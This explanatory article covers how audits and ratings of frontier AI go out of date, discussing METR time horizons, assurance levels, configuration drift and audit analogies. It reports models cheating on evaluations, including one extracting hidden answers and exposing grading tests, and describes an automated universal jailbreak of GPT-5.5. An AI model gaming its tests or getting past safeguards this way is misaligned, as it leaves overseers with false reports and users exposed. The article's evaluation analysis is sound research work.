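# Use of Older and Indirect Assessments in Auditing and Rating Frontier AI Systems

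## What audits and ratings of frontier AI cover, and when an older or indirect one is used

A frontier AI audit is an outside examination of one of the most capable AI systems, or of the company that builds it. Governments, insurers and business customers use audits, test results and scorecards to judge whether a system is safe enough to release, buy or keep using. The evidence behind these judgements is often older than the system. A tester may have examined a version that the developer has since retrained, or an inspector may have visited the company six months earlier. Some raters have no test results for the system and work from published documents. Whether such evidence supports a statement about the current system depends first on what the examiner looked at.

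### Models, systems and the words for examining them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outside auditing should work, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Under this definition, an unchanged model can stop being frontier because its rivals improve. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Biometric Update described in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would instead set a fixed threshold. It would cover any system whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a model above that threshold would stay above it even as its rivals improved.

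A model is a trained network, stored as a very large file of numerical parameters. Developers save copies of those parameters during training, called checkpoints. People use a deployed system, which combines a checkpoint with standing instructions, tools it can call, input and output filters, memory, usage limits and software that decides which of several models answers a request. Brundage and colleagues point out that two systems running the same checkpoint can pose quite different risks, because a new tool or a looser filter can change what a malicious user gets out of the system. Developers also run many models at once, including internal research versions, previews for partners and versions tuned for a single customer. The statement "the model passed its safety tests" therefore doesn't identify which model passed, or inside which system.

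An evaluation measures some property of a model, a system or a company, such as how often a model completes a set of hacking tasks. Verification checks whether a claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for anything that does either or both. They reserve "audit" for a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, to give other people assurance about them. For a frontier AI audit, they also require the auditor to come from outside the company and have access to non-public information.

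They do not define certification or rating. In ordinary usage, a certifier declares that something meets a stated standard, and a rater places systems or companies on a scale so that outsiders can compare them. An evaluation report describes what a particular checkpoint did on particular dates, but people read a certificate or grade as current until somebody withdraws it, however old the underlying results are.

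### Whether any government issues an official rating

There appears to be no official public rating of frontier AI systems in the United States or the United Kingdom, though practice elsewhere may differ. Both governments do test models, in Britain through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science ministry. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. One of the institute's more recent findings is that leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A rater could use that measurement, but it is not a grade. AISI's findings are not binding, and its methods differ from those of its counterparts abroad. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, this has led some critics to argue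 that such tests cannot be a basis for declaring a model safe or unsafe.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, an article in The Decoder, reported that by May 2026 CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers also give the agency versions with weaker safeguards, so some of its results concern systems the public never uses.

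The closest thing to an official American rating of frontier AI is secret. Under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified cyber benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The classification is based on hacking capability, has no public definition, and does not certify that a model is safe. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, with no outside party to catch errors. The White House does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, whose columnist sees little expectation that anyone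 can truly certify a model as safe.

Outside government, the main documents are system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model or system, often with some test results. Private groups also publish scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

The US may yet adopt an official scale for AI hazards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, says AI has "no common measuring stick" and proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The pending Frontier Act, one of the bills WLRN surveyed in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), would authorise a new Commerce Department official to license independent organisations to assess AI companies. But in early December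 2026 the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law. The heads of the leading companies signed an accord with President Trump in September that includes internal and external auditors, but it is voluntary.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

There is no official scale for rating AI systems, but Brundage and colleagues have proposed one for audits, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, given how long the auditors had and what they could see. An auditor could therefore conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

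| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several checkpoints and variants, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
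| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the models' internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; internal safety arguments; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
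| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several colluding parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; full organisational access for several independent teams; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and systems with safeguards removed | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

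Elicitation, in the first row, means the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A team that does this poorly will understate the model's capabilities.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1, the lowest level on the scale, the peak of current practice. They count among its first examples a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They estimate, with what they describe as great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000–$600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend that every frontier system get at least an AAL-1 audit and that the leading developers aim to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

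They also remark that AAL-1 conclusions "have a short half-life" and reveal relatively little about the company as a whole. They do not give a figure for the half-life there, but elsewhere they warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. For example, the imaginary auditors in one of their sample conclusions state that in three weeks, using API access (a software channel for sending a model requests), they found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That statement is limited to a period, a method and an absence of evidence, and shortening it to "the system cannot assist with novel cyberattacks" would remove all three limits.

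Audits at higher assurance levels stay current longer, mainly because auditors keep checking the system. At AAL-2, they check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. This catches some configuration drift, meaning later changes to a system that leave an audit outdated. At AAL-3, a certification automatically loses standing when a material change occurs. Without continued monitoring, even a deep audit that accurately described a system in March may be a poor guide to it in June.

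### When assessors fall back on older or indirect evidence

Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has, that assessments were one-off rather than continuous, and that companies frequently updated their systems without giving third parties the access to reassess them. Until third parties can reassess an updated system, their latest assessment covers an earlier version.

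Time before a release is short as well. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public launch. It got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and cut the scope of its work. The voluntary standard AEF-1, which several evaluation organisations have adopted, puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more. A policy head at Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. That schedule leaves teams little time to repeat earlier tests on the final version, which adds pressure to reuse older results.

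A dated assessment is one that people still rely on even though the system, its setting or the available tests have changed since it was made. A proxy assessment uses evidence about something else, such as a related model, a benchmark or the company's procedures, in place of a direct assessment of the system. An assessment can be both, as when a developer cites last year's tests of a smaller related model. Using either kind is not always careless. For example, governance changes more slowly than software, so a company's reporting lines need less frequent inspection.

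### The inference from then to now

Suppose an examiner found something out about system A at time 1, and somebody now claims the same of system B at time 2. The finding supports the claim only if three premises hold together:

- *Sameness*: B does not differ from A in ways that matter to the claim.
- *Surroundings*: between time 1 and time 2, neither the setting in which the system operates nor the methods of attack changed in ways that matter to the claim.
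- *Measurement*: the test measured the property that the claim is about.

This is a reconstruction of how the reasoning has to go, not a rule from an auditing standard. Much of the difficulty is in the phrase "in ways that matter", which has no meaning until someone states the claim. If the claim is about whether a system can help with a cyberattack, a new tool for running code may matter a great deal, while a redesigned menu does not. If a premise fails, the claim about B may still be true, but the finding about A is no longer a reason to believe it.

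A fresh, direct test removes most of the doubt about sameness and surroundings, but none of the doubt about measurement. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. Small doubts also add up. If an auditor is 90 per cent confident of each of the three premises, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. A rater who treats the old finding as settled therefore ignores a chance of more than one in four that at least one premise is false.

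An invented case illustrates the premises. In March an outside team spends three weeks testing a checkpoint of a model called Heron and finds no evidence that it can break into a well-defended company network. In April the developer trains Heron further on programming and gives it a tool for running code, then releases this version in May under the same name. Also in May, independent researchers publish prompts and supporting software that help models of this type perform considerably better at hacking. In June a rating organisation grades Heron "low cyber risk", citing the March test.

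The March report is still accurate, but the grade is for the system people are using in June. It is doubtful that this system can be treated as the same one that was tested, because extra training in programming and a tool for running code are both directly relevant to hacking. The developer could rerun the March tasks on the May release and perhaps show that the changes made little difference. Until somebody does, the test is connected to the current product mostly by a shared name.

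Even if the developer had released the March checkpoint unchanged, the team's negative result would now be weaker evidence, because the team used the methods available in March and better ones now exist. The new prompts would not have weakened a finding that Heron *could* break in, because it would already have succeeded without them.

What the March test measured depends on the kind of tasks it used, which the grade leaves out. If the tasks were short exercises with known flaws, they measured skill at short exercises, and it was doubtful from the start that the results applied to well-defended networks. Rerunning the same exercises on the May release would not remove that doubt. The date on the rating does not help either, because a reader who sees a June grade for a May product has no reason to suspect that the evidence is older than the product.

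## How an assessment goes out of date

An assessment can go out of date in five ways. The developer may retrain the model or change the software around it. Testers may learn to elicit more capability from an unchanged model. Attackers and users may start doing new things with it. Scores on the test may also stop meaning what they once did. Retraining and software changes weaken the premise that the system is the same, better elicitation and new uses or attacks weaken the premise about its surroundings, and a change in what scores mean weakens the premise about measurement.

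Many of the available figures are time horizons. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs a model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can complete. People often mistake it for how long the model can work on its own, an error METR (2026) corrected in a January note on the measure's limits. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

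### Retrained weights

Further training changes a model's parameters (its weights), and can affect performance on some tasks much more than on others. In a March analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, on public tasks that the older model had not fully mastered. METR had published its estimates for the two models only two months apart. The success rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent on a task about tuning a small chat model by reinforcement learning, and from 0 to 83 per cent on one about finding a formula to fit data. Both models failed another task every time. If an auditor had written in December that Anthropic's best model could not tune a chat model this way, the statement would have been correct at the time but false by late February.

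Versions that share a name can differ too, though it may be hard to tell by how much. When METR (2026) introduced an enlarged set of tasks in January, it gave separate horizons for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, 0314 and 1106. Their horizons were 5.4 and 8.5 minutes on the old tasks, an apparent gain of more than half, but 3.5 and 3.6 minutes on the new ones. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily in both comparisons. New weights are therefore a reason to test again, even when the developer describes the update as minor, but they do not establish that the model has become more capable.

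### Configuration drift and other abstraction errors

A developer can change a system a great deal without changing the model's weights. Instructions, tools and filters can all change, and Brundage and colleagues also list the databases and search engines a model draws on and the thresholds at which monitoring raises an alarm. A developer might swap one safety classifier for another, or change how some users' requests are routed at some times of day. Configuration drift misleads an auditor who treats the tested setup as a stand-in for the product without establishing that the two matched and would keep matching for long enough. If the auditor tested a staging copy, the trial version that developers keep separate from the live product, the two may have differed from the start.

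METR has measured a mild case of this. In January 2026 it moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the same tasks with both. The estimated time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 for GPT-4o and from 94 to 78 for o3, another OpenAI model, but rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The differences in task scores were statistically significant only for GPT-4o and o3. When METR repeated the comparison with three models on its enlarged task set, the two frameworks produced nearly the same results. So a software change that nobody intended to affect the results may have reduced one model's measured time horizon by a third and left others about the same. Auditors worry most about adding a tool or loosening a filter, and METR's comparison does not show how large those effects would be.

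Brundage and colleagues class configuration drift as one of four "abstraction errors", in which an auditor assesses one part correctly but is wrong about the whole. Another is portfolio blindness, in which the auditor finds the flagship product well controlled but misses an internal tool with much broader permissions. The third error is assuming that a system is safe because its components are. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat but still contribute to the same harm when other software chains its answers together over many steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low. The fourth error is boundary mismatch. A company may guard its public service carefully but leave its training computers or stored weights exposed, and a thief who takes the weights can run them without any of the product's filters. At least two frontier developers have had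 research secrets stolen.

Drift is the only one of the four errors that requires time to pass. An auditor can make the other three on the day of the inspection, but they can also arise later. For example, an audit that covered every model in March has a blind spot as soon as the developer builds a new internal model in April. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors can best form confident judgements by assessing the company as a whole, but such an assessment can still go out of date as parts of the company change.

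### Better elicitation of an unchanged model

A finding about what a model cannot do may expire even if the weights and the product stay the same, because it depended on how hard the testers tried. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the AI Security Institute on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have considerably underestimated the model's ability to attack networks. Even the result at 100 million is a lower bound, because performance was still rising.

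Extra budget helps most where success is easy to check, as it often is in hacking, because the model can keep trying until something works. For that reason OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success alongside the success rate. If an attack works once in twenty attempts, a tester who tries it a few times may well see no successes. Twenty independent attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, and the average cost of a success is the price of twenty attempts. Whether that is reassuring depends on the price of an attempt, which can change after the audit.

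Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges with a harness that used compaction, which condenses earlier work so that the important parts stay available during a long run. A harness without compaction would have understated the model's ability. METR found little difference between its two frameworks on the enlarged task set, so harness effects are not always large. Their size probably depends on the length of the task and on what the old harness lacked.

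OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its products, but its advice here would tend to make those products look more dangerous, which is some reason to take it at face value. OpenAI also distinguishes two purposes that readers of old test results often confuse. A tester should hold the harness fixed to compare two models fairly, but to find out the most a model can do, the tester should use the strongest harness a capable user would have. A comparison from last year can therefore still be fair but give a poor estimate of what either model can do now.

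### New attacks and new uses

A safeguard test may go out of date even if the product hasn't changed, because attackers learn and their tools improve. When the AI Security Institute evaluated GPT-5.5, its specialists found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that got past the model's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write software that inserted the pattern automatically and preserved it through long exchanges. OpenAI says a test limited to simpler prompting would have supported only a narrower claim about the safeguards. It gives no success rates with and without the added software, so the case shows that better tools strengthen an attack, but not by how much. As coding agents improve, more people can build software of this kind.

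Ordinary use changes too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how heavily the company's own researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, up 62 per cent in a month, and the 90th percentile was $23,000, up 105 per cent. A test budget set in September to match the company's heavy users would have been about half of October's level. Few assessments of how people use a system can stay accurate when use doubles in a month, though spending is a crude sign of risk and part of the increase may reflect better models.

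### Tests that wear out

A test goes out of date when models solve nearly all of it, when the answers leak, when testers find faulty questions, or when models learn to cheat. METR has documented all four problems in its own work, so its time horizon measure is an unusually well-recorded example.

To see why solving too much is a problem, it helps to know how METR gets its number. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

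p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The slope β describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon; with a slope of one half, the tasks would have to be a sixteenth as long. Fitting the curve well requires plenty of failures on long tasks. METR's suite of about 230 tasks has only 31 that take eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. For most of those 31, METR had to estimate the human time instead of measuring it.

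Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to limit the upper end of its estimated time horizon. METR put the horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had enlarged its task suite only in January, but in its progress report for February it described the suite as "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). Since May, METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

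With so few failures to anchor the curve, small choices in the analysis can change the estimate. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent success at a longer task length, so the mistake lengthened their estimated time horizons. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed older ones less. METR had published its estimate for Opus 4.6 eleven days before the correction. A scorecard that copied a recent model's figure in February may therefore have kept a number that METR had withdrawn, even though the model had not changed.

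The correction did not remove the sensitivity. As an experiment, METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. In the real data, the model sometimes fails trivial tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the curve, which moves the point of 50% success to longer tasks.

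Leaked answers are harder to establish. METR has published about 15 per cent of its tasks and asks developers not to train on them. Leaving those tasks out moves the horizon by 5 to 10 per cent for most models, but it cut the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The size of that drop suggests contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate, because the model is especially good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of the public tasks pose. It takes the gap as a sign of how much a few tasks can change the result. An outsider cannot fully check whether the scores are legitimate, because part of the evidence is Anthropic's word.

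Fixing a test also changes its results. In the January revision METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to exploit or the scoring had errors. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent, and the estimate for the 1106 version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others from public use, so nobody outside those companies can now retest the withdrawn models on the improved tasks.

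Cheating has undermined assessments the most. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test, or uses a method that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's time horizon at first appeared to be about 13 hours, but fell to about 6 after human reviewers disallowed such cases. In June 2026 METR evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. The model's result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

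| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three ways of scoring the cheated runs is obviously right. Counting a cheated run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Discarding the runs removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work, relying instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.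 That conclusion may well be right, but the direct test could not establish it. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, and METR warns readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR has since built a replacement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, such as designing a new evaluation. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. With harder tasks, the test can measure stronger models again, but comparing figures from the old and new suites is risky, as the January revision had already shown on a smaller scale.

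### The arithmetic of age

A reader can estimate how far the field has moved since an assessment even without knowing what changed. If the horizon of the best models doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months. Choosing D is difficult because METR gives three values that depend on the starting year, and Newsroom America reports a doubling every four months.

| Doubling time | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
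|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 2.0 | 4.1 | 17 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

The values in days predate the March correction, which lowered the most recent horizons and so would lengthen the shorter doubling times somewhat. The table can be roughly checked against METR's January 2026 observation that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its original paper. That growth falls between the factor of 4.8 expected from a four-month doubling time and the 8.4 expected from an 89-day one.

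The ratio is more trustworthy than the horizons behind it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A 10 per cent error in a four-month doubling time would put the twelve-month ratio between about 6.6 and 10 instead of at 8.

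A change in the underlying pace would matter much more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If growth sped up by the same amount from a four-month doubling time, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 64 in twelve months instead of 8, with a range of 15 to 512. These figures are only illustrative, because the estimate covers one company and rests on tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

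In that study, METR began work on 12 August and published on 5 November, so its earliest evidence was already 12 weeks old at publication. The correct starting point for t is therefore the date of the test, which a report may not give prominently.

Whether any of this carries over to real work is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares benchmark extrapolations with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that models complete real research tasks with an 80 per cent success rate when the tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting the company's figure upwards, and about nine minutes long at Google. The extrapolations give tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the real figure at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend. If he is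 right, the table overstates how quickly a finding about practical research work goes out of date. Even so, such findings may not stay accurate for long. OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46 per cent in October, so a statement from March that they usually fail at such work was nearly out of date by October.

The formula describes a succession of newer models. A model whose weights, software and budget stay fixed does not become eight times more capable in a year, so multiplying its old score by eight would be wrong. The factor applies directly to claims about a developer's newest models, such as "this company's systems cannot yet do a week of engineering work unaided". It applies indirectly to a fixed model, because attackers can use newer models against it. The factor does not measure danger, because a task eight times as long does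 not necessarily do eight times the harm.

### Which findings last

Some findings go out of date more easily than others. A finding that a model *can* do something is the most durable because, as in the Heron case, no later harness or budget takes the ability away. Such a finding can still be wrong from the start, as it was for some of the successes first credited to GPT-5.4, which were cheating. Findings about a deployed system are also less secure than findings about weights, since a jailbreak may stop working the day the developer changes a filter.

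A finding that a model *cannot* do something goes out of date much sooner, but how much sooner depends on the margin of failure. GPT-4 has a time horizon of under four minutes, so it would need a more than hundredfold improvement to reliably do eight-hour engineering tasks. None of the results on budgets and harnesses show a gain close to that size. But a model that narrowly failed with 10 million tokens might succeed with 100 million. Even a total failure by a developer's newest model is weak evidence that its next model will fail. On at least one task, the success rate rose from 0 per cent with Opus 4.5 to 100 per cent with Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 also failed one of the tasks that Opus 4.5 always failed. An auditor who reports only "did not succeed" omits the margin, which later readers most need to judge whether the finding still holds.

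In comparisons between two fixed models, the order holds up fairly well but the size of the gap holds up badly. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the 1106 version of GPT-4 on METR's old tasks and 59 times on the new ones, so a rater who had turned the ratio into a score would have had to change it. A claim that a model is the best goes out of date with the next good release. On 20 March METR described Opus 4.6 as the top performer on its measure. Seven weeks later it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon at 80 per cent success was about four hours on Naam's chart, compared with little more than one for Opus 4.6.

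Claims that safeguards hold are the easiest to overturn, because they cover every attack available to the people the safeguards are meant to stop, including attacks nobody has devised yet. A single successful attack refutes such a claim, and an attack can succeed because the model has new weights, the filter is looser, or the attacker has a larger budget or is cleverer. The developer can then fix the weakness, which makes the finding of failure out of date as well. The earlier favourable finding still does not apply after the fix, because the auditors tested safeguards that are no longer in use.

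## How established auditors and inspectors justify using older evidence

Accountants, certifiers, device regulators and bank supervisors all reuse old findings because examining everything again each time would cost too much. Their rules set out what an assessor may reuse, under what conditions and for how long. Economists have measured how quickly bank inspections go out of date by comparing old inspection ratings with newer but indirect financial data.

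### Financial audits

Auditors of company accounts in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing. One of them, ISA 330, covers how an auditor responds to the risk of serious errors in the accounts. The Australian version is *Auditing Standard ASA 330 The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks* (2021), from the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB). An auditor who complies with ASA 330 can also comply with ISA 330.

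The standard separates tests of controls from substantive procedures. In a test of controls, the auditor checks whether the company's own safeguards against error work in practice, such as a rule that a second manager approves every large payment. In a substantive procedure, the auditor looks for errors in the figures themselves. The rules on reusing evidence from previous years concern controls. The auditor must carry out substantive procedures every year on each important type of transaction, balance and disclosure, whatever last year's audit found.

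An auditor who wants to rely on an earlier test of a control must first find out whether the control has changed significantly since. This means observing or inspecting the control as well as asking the company about it. If a change affects the relevance of the old evidence, the auditor tests the control again in the current audit. Otherwise, the auditor may rely on the old test, but must retest the control at least once in every third audit. With annual audits, a test from 2024 could support the opinions on 2025 and 2026, and a new test would be due in 2027. Auditors must also test some controls every year, so that they don't test them all in one year and none in the next two.

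An auditor who intends to rely on a control over what the standard calls a significant risk must test that control in the current period rather than reuse an older test, even if the control has not changed.

Three audits is a maximum, and in choosing an interval the auditor must consider factors such as whether a control is manual or automated, how often it failed in earlier audits, and whether the people who operate it have left. The auditor must also consider whether the lack of a change in a control poses a risk because circumstances have changed. A limit on payments that was adequate for a small company may be useless after the company has grown tenfold. In that case, the premise of sameness holds but the premise about surroundings fails. An AI safeguard that a developer has left unchanged since March, while attackers have learned new methods, has the same weakness.

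AUASB also warns that finding no errors through substantive procedures does not show that the related controls work. There may have been no errors for the controls to catch. An AI developer would be making the same mistake if it cited six months without a serious incident as evidence that its safeguards still hold, because perhaps nobody capable tried to get past them.

Auditors often do part of their work before the financial year ends, then extend the conclusions to the year-end with a limited update called a roll-forward. Suppose an auditor checks a company's unpaid invoices as of 30 September, for accounts that close on 31 December. The auditor must then cover the remaining three months with further substantive procedures, usually combined with tests of controls. This work must provide "a reasonable basis for extending the audit conclusions" to the year-end. For controls tested partway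 through the year, the auditor must obtain evidence about significant changes since then and decide what else to check. If the September work revealed unexpected errors, the auditor must also reconsider the plan for the remaining months.

A roll-forward always involves some new evidence about the later period, and the gap it covers cannot be longer than the accounting period. A rating organisation that only changes the date on a March test to June has gathered no new evidence about the months in between.

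These rules may soon change. In August the IAASB, which writes the international standards, proposed revisions to ISA 330 and two related standards, with comments due by 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026). Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for final versions. According to the summary in AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the revised standard would clarify that using evidence from a previous period may be appropriate. It would also drop the requirement to carry out substantive procedures on every important item regardless of risk. Tests of controls alone could then be enough where the risk is neither significant nor at the higher end of the scale and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level.

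Together, the two changes could make old evidence carry more weight. At present, an auditor who relies on a two-year-old test of a control still examines this year's figures, and may discover that the control has stopped working. Under the proposal, auditors might not examine this year's figures for some low-risk items. To compensate, they would have to judge at the end whether their evidence as a whole was sufficient. They would also have to avoid favouring evidence that confirms what they already believe, which is a temptation for an auditor who hopes to find that nothing has changed.

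### Certificates, bridge letters and approval by similarity

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note that frontier AI developers obtain security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2 and usually disclose them on web pages called trust centres. The researchers find little evidence that outside assurance yet covers how these companies are governed as a whole or whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

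In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters. The more demanding version, Type 2, covers how the controls worked over a past period, often six or twelve months. A customer who signs a contract in February may receive a report whose period ended in September. To cover the gap, service companies issue a bridge letter stating that they know of no material change to their controls since the period ended. These letters usually cover about three months.

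The company writes the bridge letter, and the accountant normally neither tests nor signs it. The letter is therefore much weaker than a roll-forward, although both extend an older finding. An auditor following ISA 330 could not accept the company's word alone that a control was unchanged. If the letter turns out to be false, the customer can point to it as a named company's statement, which is of some use in a contract dispute. But a company cannot declare a change that it has not noticed, and the letter does not show whether the unchanged controls still work.

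Certificates for management systems last longer. Those issued under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, normally run for three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which is smaller than the original audit, and carries out a full reassessment before the certificate expires. The justification is that the certificate covers how the organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects its mistakes, and these arrangements can stay the same while its products change. For the same reason, the certificate gives very little information about what any particular model can do. A developer could replace its best model several times between audits and still be entitled to keep the certificate.

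Medical device regulators reuse a finding about one product to approve another. Under the American 510(k) route, a manufacturer can sell a new device if it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must provide evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Makers of familiar products therefore don't have to repeat full clinical trials for each small improvement.

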